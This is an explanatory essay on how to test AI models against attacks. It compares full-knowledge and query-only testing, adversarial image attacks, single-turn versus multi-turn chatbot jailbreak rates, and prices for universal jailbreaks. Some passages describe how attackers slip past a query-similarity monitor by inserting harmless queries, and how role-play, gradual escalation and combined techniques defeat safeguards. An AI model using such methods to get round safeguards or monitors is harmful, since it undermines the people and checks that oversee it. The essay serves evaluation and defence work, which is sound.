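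Eykholt and colleagues criticise a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues about software that detects hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. Xu and colleagues assumed that a doctor or nurse could know everything about the detector. Even the attacker to whom they gave only partial information would need to know roughly 24,700 of a week's access requests, whereas Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Anyone able to obtain the detector would probably need help from the IT department, and someone there could bypass it altogether.

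Eykholt and colleagues then tested a simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were very similar, as successive steps of an attack usually are. A query-only attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier eventually succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, but in only 24 with it. Adding adversarial training reduced that to 13. Testing the model alone would have greatly overstated the danger from this attack.

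An attacker who expects the monitor can send harmless queries between the steps of the attack. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between steps, the number of successes against the adversarially trained classifier rose from 13 to 23, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps made the attack succeed almost every time. The extra queries take time and money. The monitor cannot stop a thief, who can prepare the attack on a private copy and upload only the finished picture. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that stopping such a picture requires a robust model.

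In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the objection into financial advice for companies. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

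z = p · A

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error caused by an attack costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

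z = c · p · A / (1 − p + c · p)

With c = 10, the robust model could lose 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not return the money.

One estimate, based on judgment rather than measurement, puts the probability of a full-knowledge attack on a typical company close to zero. The reasoning is that someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a criminal who can secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record.

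Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they make exceptions for governments, banks, and successful companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also recommend robust models after a theft of data, or when customers receive a copy of the software that they can take apart. A large AI company selling access to its model through an interface supplies many other businesses, so the general advice may not apply to it. The advice is also about building robust models, so a developer who follows it can still run a full-knowledge test and respond to the results by adding a filter or protecting the weights better, which may cost much less than retraining.

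### Why test with full knowledge anyway

Companies do lose control of their secrets. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers found source code and login details belonging to the facial recognition company Clearview AI on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the model. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint included its spam filter's scores in email headers. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used it to design messages that got past the original.

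Raff and colleagues see such cases mainly as failures of ordinary security, and note that other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked. They treat a robust model as a second line of defence. This is fair, but a developer that expects its first line to fail occasionally still needs to know how well the second one works. They also doubt that anyone able to build their own model would bother to copy one through its interface. The extraction campaigns that Anthropic alleged in 2026 suggest otherwise, if the allegations are true.

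Full-knowledge tests can also find faults much faster. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiments without a monitor, a gradient attack needed an average of 7 queries to fool the ordinary classifier, while the query-only attack needed 63. With the same limit on changes to the test pictures, the gradient attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 2%, but the query-only attack only to 43%. A tester who used only the query-only attack would have missed roughly two-fifths of the pictures on which the classifier could fail.

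Developers also need fast attacks to repair their models. Adversarial training requires new adversarial examples at every step, and Uesato and colleagues say it would be impractical with gradient-free methods, which are orders of magnitude slower. The developer already has the weights, so it can use faster, gradient-based methods without giving anyone new access. It can then run each successful attack through the live service, with the filters and query limits on, to see which would work for a customer today.

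## Testing through the interface that users have

A query-only test should show what an attacker with an ordinary account and no inside information could do now. The result depends heavily on how the test is set up, and researchers have made some mistakes that exaggerate the danger and others that hide it.

### Running a query-only test

A developer that wants to know how well its chatbot resists jailbreaks by ordinary customers should first fix the configuration to match the one customers get. It records the model version, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, and the settings that users can change. Testers need ordinary accounts, because staff accounts may bypass some checks. If an engineer adjusts a filter during testing, the testers should report the results from before and after the change separately, because the adjusted system is a different one.

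The threat scenario determines the testers' limits, which might be five accounts, 1,000 messages per account and two weeks. Messages that the input filter blocks count towards the message limit, because an attacker would have had to send them too. The developer also has to decide whether to leave account bans on during the test. Leaving them on is more realistic, but the test may end early and reveal little about the model. The developer can instead switch them off and record when each ban would have happened.

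Practising on surrogates doesn't use up any of these messages. The testers should choose surrogates that the attacker in the scenario could obtain, such as open-weight models, and not the developer's unreleased models. A poor choice of surrogate can make the system look safer than it is.

The testers then try an attack, look at the replies and change the attack. This makes the test more realistic, but if they spend a week adjusting an attack to 50 harmful requests, it will probably work better on those 50 than on others. They can avoid this bias by developing the attack on one set of requests and measuring its success on another. They may still vary the wording during the measurement if they follow a procedure they fixed beforehand.

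Graders should judge only what reached the user. They should write their criteria before the test and should not know which attack produced each answer. In a test of an image-screening service, they should look at the picture as it appears on the website. If the picture is too distorted for anyone to recognise the banned content, the attack has failed.

The testers know only whether a message got an answer, a refusal or an error. The developer has to look up each attempt in its logs to find out which layer stopped a blocked message and whether the monitoring flagged any successful ones. Suppose the developer switched off account bans for the test, and the testers sent 4,000 messages about 100 harmful requests and got one harmful answer each to 20 of the requests. The attack success rate is 20% of requests but 0.5% of messages. If the logs show that the service would normally have banned the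 accounts before 14 of the 20 answers, the success rate with bans is 6% of requests.

The 6% figure rests on the assumption that the testers would have behaved the same way with the bans on, but an attacker who expects bans may be more careful. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) describes attacks on image classifiers that try to avoid flagged queries. These attacks sent many more queries in total than the original versions. A developer that relies on bans needs to know the number of flagged queries, while one that relies on prices or rate limits needs to know the total.

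### Tests that overstate the danger

Researchers usually run query-only attacks on a model on their own computer, which is faster and cheaper than attacking a real service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, argue that this habit has made the attacks look too effective. Recent studies had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), the same researchers explain three mistakes that inflate such figures:

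- Skipping the compression. Cloud services usually receive pictures as JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space. Many researchers add their changes to the uncompressed picture, so they never find out how much of the attack JPEG would remove.
- Sending impossible pictures. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, but an attack called Bandits sends values outside this range while it estimates the gradient. A real service would reject them.
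- Changing the picture after resizing. A service shrinks a large picture before classifying it. Some researchers alter the small version, which assumes that the attacker knows the size the model uses. It also leaves far fewer pixels to search.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built their own cloud service with three well-known classifiers behind an interface. They attacked 1,000 pictures with at most 1,000 queries each and ε = 0.05. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, succeeded less often and needed more queries on the service than on a local model. The Bandits attack did much worse. When the service shrinks a picture, it ignores many of the pixels, and changing those pixels gives the attack no information about the gradient. SimBA, a simpler attack that changes one pixel at a time, succeeded on only about 5% of pictures on both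 the service and the local model.

These experiments show that the set-up matters, but not how well any company's product would resist the attacks. Wu and colleagues timed queries to two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, but in the longer paper they ran the attacks on the service they had built.

A local model can answer over 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds per query, so 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes. An experiment with 100 pictures, three attacks and three classifiers took 120 hours.

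An attacker can avoid some of this delay by sending queries at the same time. Google's service answered one query in just under half a second and 20 simultaneous queries in 1.1 seconds, although Imagga took 22 seconds to answer 20. Wu and colleagues cut the total time by a factor of about five by attacking many pictures at once on their own service, with little effect on the success rate. A tester who sends queries one at a time may therefore overestimate how much protection a slow service provides.

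Even a picture that fools the real classifier may be of little use to the attacker. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) checked whether altered pictures survived JPEG compression, escaped an automatic detector and looked normal to people. They used four attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE, to alter pictures of cats so that a classifier would label them "dog". The attacks had access to the classifier's scores, and the researchers ran the classifier themselves.

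| Attack | Pictures that kept their effect after compression | Detector's score (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT, which changes wave patterns instead of pixels | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

The Square Attack needed relatively few queries and did comparatively well against compression, but the detector caught most of its pictures and people noticed the changes. SimBA-DCT produced the most natural-looking pictures, but compression stopped nearly all of them from working. ECLIPSE had the best overall balance, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture. Someone who ranked the attacks by query count would choose ones that are unlikely to work on a website that compresses and screens its uploads.

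In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues report that ECLIPSE succeeded against compression in 89% of cases, compared with 27% for the Square Attack. These figures count an attack as successful if compression lowered the classifier's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence exceeds 0.5, so the confidence could then fall to 0.25 and the attack would still count, even if the classifier now rated "cat" as more likely. The table uses a stricter measure, a loss of less than 0.05.

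The results in any one row come from different sets of pictures. The maximum change allowed to pictures in the survey of 127 people was half that in the other two tests, so the pictures that people found inconspicuous were not the ones that survived compression.

The compression test may also understate how well the attack would work in practice. Panebianco and colleagues compressed each picture after the attack had finished. A real service would compress every picture submitted, so the attacker would see scores for compressed pictures throughout and could keep only the changes that still worked after compression.

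### Tests that understate the danger

Weak attacks cause the opposite error by making a system look more robust than it is. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) reviews 164 query-only attacks on image classifiers. It sorts them by what the interface returns and by what data and models the attacker starts with, and finds large gaps in the research.

Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for this case, by Ilyas and colleagues, and none for attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. Most attackers are probably in this second position, because they can collect pictures from the internet but can't get the developer's private ones.

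Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to an interface that returns only the top label and its score. The adapted attack beat the one by Ilyas and colleagues, but it mostly did worse than a third attack that used only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the score, the existing attacks for this kind of interface must be well short of the best possible, and a developer who relied on them would underestimate the risk of returning a score.

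Researchers can also make an older attack look weak by withholding help they give to a new one. Tashiro and colleagues gave their attack four surrogates and compared it with the Square Attack, which had none. Their attack averaged 1,242 queries and the Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same surrogates. They built pictures that fooled the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran the Square Attack only on those that failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and the combined attack worked on every picture.

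A developer who read only the original comparison might have thought that a limit of 500 queries would stop most of these attacks. However, the surrogates were trained on data very similar to the target's. An attacker facing a private system may not have similar data, and would then save fewer queries.

Attackers also need computing time on their own machines, which most comparisons leave out or measure badly. Researchers usually stop every transfer attack after the same number of steps, often 40 if it has to produce a particular wrong label. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five pictures. The success rate of one fast attack rose from under 20% of pictures to nearly 80%, in less time than a slower attack needed to complete 40 steps. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but their success against the target kept rising long afterwards, so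 a tester who stops once the surrogate gives the wrong label will often stop too early.

The best attack can depend on whether queries or computing time are scarcer. Among attacks that use only the model's predicted label, one that involves careful planning of each query had the highest success rate when few queries were allowed. RayS, a much simpler attack, did far better for the same computing time. The greater threat is therefore the careful attack for a service that charges high prices for queries, and RayS for one that allows unlimited free queries.

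### Single messages and whole conversations

Testers can easily understate the danger of a chatbot if they send one message and stop when the model refuses. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) measured how much difference a longer conversation makes. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and benefits if customers believe that models need extra protection.

They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting one model twice because they ran it with two settings. Each model received 2,006 single messages. The researchers also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model. In these, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into parts, take on a role or build up to it gradually. The table gives the success rates of the single messages and of the multi-turn attacks for nine of the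 models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% | −34 |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |

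GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally safe against single-turn attacks, but more than twice as many multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, so the single-turn results alone would mislead a buyer. With 466 attacks, a success rate of 12% has a margin of error of about three points either way, and probably more because attacks within one conversation are not independent. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank the six models with multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%.

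Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. A result that names the model but not the reasoning setting could be wrong by a factor of two for some users.

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks spread over a conversation better than attacks made in a single message. This is surprising, because an attacker who can send many messages could stop after one.

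The likely explanation is that Conley and Chang's single-turn and multi-turn averages come from different collections of attacks, which also use different categories of requests. The Nova models may be unusually vulnerable to tricks in the single-turn collection, or the multi-turn attacks may have been poorly suited to them. In either case, 8% is not an upper limit for Nova 2 Lite, since about a third of the single messages worked. The differences between the collections may also explain part of the increase for other models, such as Gemini 3 Pro.

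Success rates also varied by strategy. Averaged over all the models, role-play worked in 30% of attempts and gradual escalation in 20%. Within each strategy, however, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Conley and Chang recommend publishing a separate rate for each strategy. They also advise buyers to review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models.

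The figures don't measure how often a finished product would fail, because the researchers tested the models without a product's usual system prompts and filters. Chang told Help Net Security that such protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. The test collection also favours prompts known to work well. Single-turn successes include profanity and specialist advice as well as more serious failures, and the researchers did not recheck the labels marking each attack as a success. The study is good evidence that single-turn scores poorly predict what happens in a conversation, but its percentages don't estimate how often customers get dangerous help.

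### What a query-only result must state

Readers need at least the following information to interpret a query-only result:

- The version of the system, the date of the test and the settings, including any reasoning mode.
- Which filters, account checks, rate limits and bans were active.
- What the interface returned, such as text, a label, the top score or every score.
- What the attacker started with, including surrogates, data and inside information.
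- The maximum number of queries, accounts and messages per conversation, and the working time and computing time available.
- Whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the final measurement used new requests or pictures.
- For pictures, the value of ε, the file format, and whether every query went through the service's own compression and resizing.
- What counted as a success, who judged it, and whether the rate is a share of requests, messages, conversations or attackers.
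- How many attempts the model refused, how many each filter blocked, and how many the monitoring flagged.

For the chatbot at the start of this section, the main result might read: "In two weeks, testers with five ordinary accounts and no inside information sent 4,000 text messages to the September version, with its filters on and account bans off. They used two open-weight surrogates and adapted their attack on separate requests before the final measurement. Two graders agreed that 20 of 100 new requests drew a harmful answer. The logs show that bans would have come before 14 of those 20 answers." A table would list the remaining settings and the blocked attempts. Without the sentence about bans, a reader would not know that they might have prevented most of the successes.

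## Measuring robustness as the cost of an attack

A 1% success rate can be a minor or a serious problem, depending on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much time or money each one takes. Few people will get through if every attempt takes a new account and a day's work, but nearly everyone who tries will succeed if a program can send thousands of messages overnight. Some evaluators therefore report the number of attempts, the working time or the money that an attacker needs.

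### Success over many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance of at least one success is 14% after 15 attempts and over 99% after 500. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, which would cost $5 at five cents each. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, this helps much more against casual attackers than against persistent ones. The chance of at least one success falls to 1.5% within 15 attempts, but is still 39% within 500.

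Attempts are rarely independent, however. A model might always answer one harmful request out of 100 and never answer the other 99. The average success rate is then 1%, but an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request gains nothing by repeating it. Whenever the chance of success varies between requests or attackers but stays fixed across attempts, the formula overstates how much persistence helps. The formula also understates the danger from an attacker who learns. For example, if the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the attacker has a 72% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts.

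Bans add another cost. Suppose that p is 1% and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then has a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban, while one with ten accounts has an 84% chance. Success still takes 100 attempts on average, but it now also takes about six accounts. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $200, the average cost of a success rises from $5 to about $1,200. A developer could therefore make an attack far more expensive without changing the model.

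### Fixing the number of attempts

Success rates are easier to compare if every model faces the same number of attempts. The AI safety startup Gray Swan reports results this way in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in December 2026. It gives the chance that an attacker seeking help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, in the same order. The attacks include whole conversations as well as single messages, so one attempt can take more work than another.

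The tracker uses a different limit for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the model processes. According to iAfrica, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, at least one of up to 15 attacks worked in 2.3% of cases for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. If the attacks were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Argon's 2.3% is not comparable with the 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which is for a single attempt at a different kind of attack.

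Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes, in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. In the competition of November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people would have succeeded within 100 messages, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the difference. The average success rate per message is therefore a poor guide to what a talented attacker can do.

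Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, although it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

### From an attacker's time to a level of risk

Counting attempts leaves out the time an attacker spends thinking between them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its collaborators have worked out how a developer could measure that time and use it to estimate risk. The starting point is AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out a plan in five steps:

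1. State which attackers and which harms the safeguards have to protect against.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The last step can be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A serious attempt to cause harm takes the novice more than two weeks.

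Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team (people the developer pays to attack the system) then tries to get the system to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. An answer as helpful as one from the model without safeguards counts as 1, and a partly useful answer counts as a fraction.

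The developer turns off account bans during this test but adds a time penalty whenever an attacker would have been banned. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks, and experts estimate how illegal methods that the team can't use would change that time.

The next step is to work out how the delay affects the attacker's chance of causing harm. Suppose that a novice can make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

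p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p is the chance of causing harm after a given time, with or without safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and may give up first. The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage if one succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with the protected model and again with no model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

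For example, suppose ten novices try each year. Half give up after 30 days and half after 60. For every day of useful requests, they spend another day and a half evading the safeguards, so 30 days of effort yield only 12 days of progress, and 60 days yield 24. The chances in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance after 60 days | Expected successes per year |
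|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Model without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.15 |

The safeguards cut the model's contribution from 0.65 successes a year to 0.10. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection, because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it took five days, the novices would have 25 and 55 days left for useful requests. A red team that measured only the time to the first harmful answer could not distinguish a jailbreak that works on one request from one that works on all of them.

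The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release, for instance by paying outsiders for jailbreaks, and promises to bring the risk back down within a month if it approaches the agreed limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month's delay would be acceptable in that case. A month would be far too long for a harm that somebody could cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

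They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Red-teaming can measure E(r), but experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed. Errors in these estimates could easily outweigh the benefit of measuring the safeguards accurately. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible way to connect test results with release decisions. The method's main advantage over a bare success rate is that critics can see which assumption the conclusion depends on and dispute it.

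### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, published prices for attacks on publicly available models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' ordinary APIs. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

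The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly over 23 core techniques. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least three-quarters of all 72 requests in that domain. They counted an attack that passed the last stage as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The table counts each attack once per model, even if it worked in several domains.

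| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak domains as the random search, so a developer could find many of these problems with an inexpensive automated test.

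No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models. Filtering may be part of the reason, because even with no jailbreak, the four companies' interfaces blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model could answer. Anthropic's blocked every request in all five domains, but Google's blocked none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Other defences can work too. OpenAI's interface blocked few requests about explosives, but no jailbreak was universal on GPT-5.6 Sol in that domain.

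FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 from attacks that were universal in at least one domain, and none of those attacks was universal in biology.

Three automated graders, all using a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. To check the graders, people labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. An attack that worked on 80% of requests might therefore score only about 61% and miss the threshold. The true counts for Grok and Gemini could well be higher. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate enough to be useful to an attacker.

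FAR.AI also turned its collection of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI considers this achievable because several companies already use the necessary defences. A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that better engineering could have stopped, but passing does not show that it is secure. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models, and FAR.AI held back some other attacks.

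By December 2026 the companies had released successors to all four models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Sol, Grok 4.7 and several versions of Gemini 4. The July prices do not apply to these models. For example, when Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other domains. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear.

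### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 is simply the amount FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, however, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tests random attacks one by one and stops at the first universal jailbreak. With simpler symbols, their formula is

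cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

- **c** is the average price of sending one request.
- **K₁** is the number of requests in a quick first check, which is 8. The attacker drops any attack that works on fewer than half of them.
- **s** is the share of attacks that pass the quick check.
- **K₂** is the number of requests in a full check, which is 103. This is usually enough to tell an attack that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%.
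- **V / W** is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try. V is the number in the collection, and W is the number expected to pass both checks.
- **D** is at least 1, and is larger when the successful attacks resemble each other. Ten copies of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

Suppose a request costs five cents, 10% of attacks pass the quick check, and 50 out of 1,000 would pass both checks. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack and tries 20 attacks, so the cost is $17.50. The cost rises to $52.50 if the successful attacks are so similar that D is 3. Without the quick check, the attacker would send 103 requests per attack and pay about $103 for the 20 attacks, even if D were 1.

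The estimates for Grok 4.5, excluding biology, range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro range from $307 to $581. Changing the settings altered the amounts considerably, but Grok always cost less to break than Gemini, and the other two models always cost the most.

These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The formula leaves out wages, replacement accounts and the cost of building the collection of attacks. Someone starting from nothing would pay more, while a skilled attacker who skips the random search might pay less. The prices are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

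The formula gives an infinite cost when no attack succeeds, because W is then zero. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with about 3, the largest value compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence. This gives the $14,200, which is a lower limit on the average an attacker would have to spend. They describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, an attacker would need about 330 tries on average, but one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35.

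The same $14,200 appears wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5, even though the companies charge different prices. That figure therefore can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What zero successes show

If a share p of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which gives the 3 in the 95% upper limit of 3/n. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same random way would count as universal jailbreaks under the same grading.

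That limit doesn't cover attacks built on other ideas, because all 1,000 attacks used the same 23 core techniques. Even if those 23 had been a random sample of all possible techniques, the failure of all of them would leave an upper limit of 12% on the share of techniques that work. The researchers chose them because they looked promising, so the 12% is only a rough guide.

The limit also does not apply to a skilled attacker. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert using the same building blocks raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 1.8% to 46%. The 500 expert-guided attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful evidence, but one person chose them and couldn't change them in response to the models' replies.

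Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose that a model either gives harmful answers to a share p₁ of test prompts, which is too high, or to a lower share p₀, which is acceptable. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the unsafe kind are multiplied by

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

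AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds that the model's harm rate is p₁ rather than p₀ by 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the whole test 59% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the evaluator would need 2,995 prompts, or almost 300,000 if the harm rate were one in 100,000.

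The number of independent prompts is often smaller than it looks, because test authors write many prompts from the same template. If 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

The formula also works for a red team that adapts its attacks, but n must then be the number of separate campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need another expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. A single campaign can still be informative. If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching this with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for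 acceptable ones. If the red team would instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

These percentages are hypothetical. To estimate the first, Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same attack on a model known to be vulnerable. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a partial control. They show that the random attacks can find weaknesses when there are many, so the zeros for the other two models aren't due to a broken test, but it's still unclear how often the attacks would find a rare weakness behind better filters. The share of acceptable models that a red team would break is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator first has to know which models are acceptable.

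Unclear reporting makes even simple comparisons difficult. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when red-teaming success rates can measure a system's safety, and Kaur summarises its conclusion for comparisons between systems as "rarely". For example, Gray Swan's 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that the newer model is worse. Gray Swan counts single breaks with attacks from its competitions, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on three-quarters of a domain.

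Kaur wants evaluators to publish the number of failures, the number of independent trials, what they counted as a trial, the upper limit and the result of a positive control. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

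## Whether hiding a defence makes it stronger

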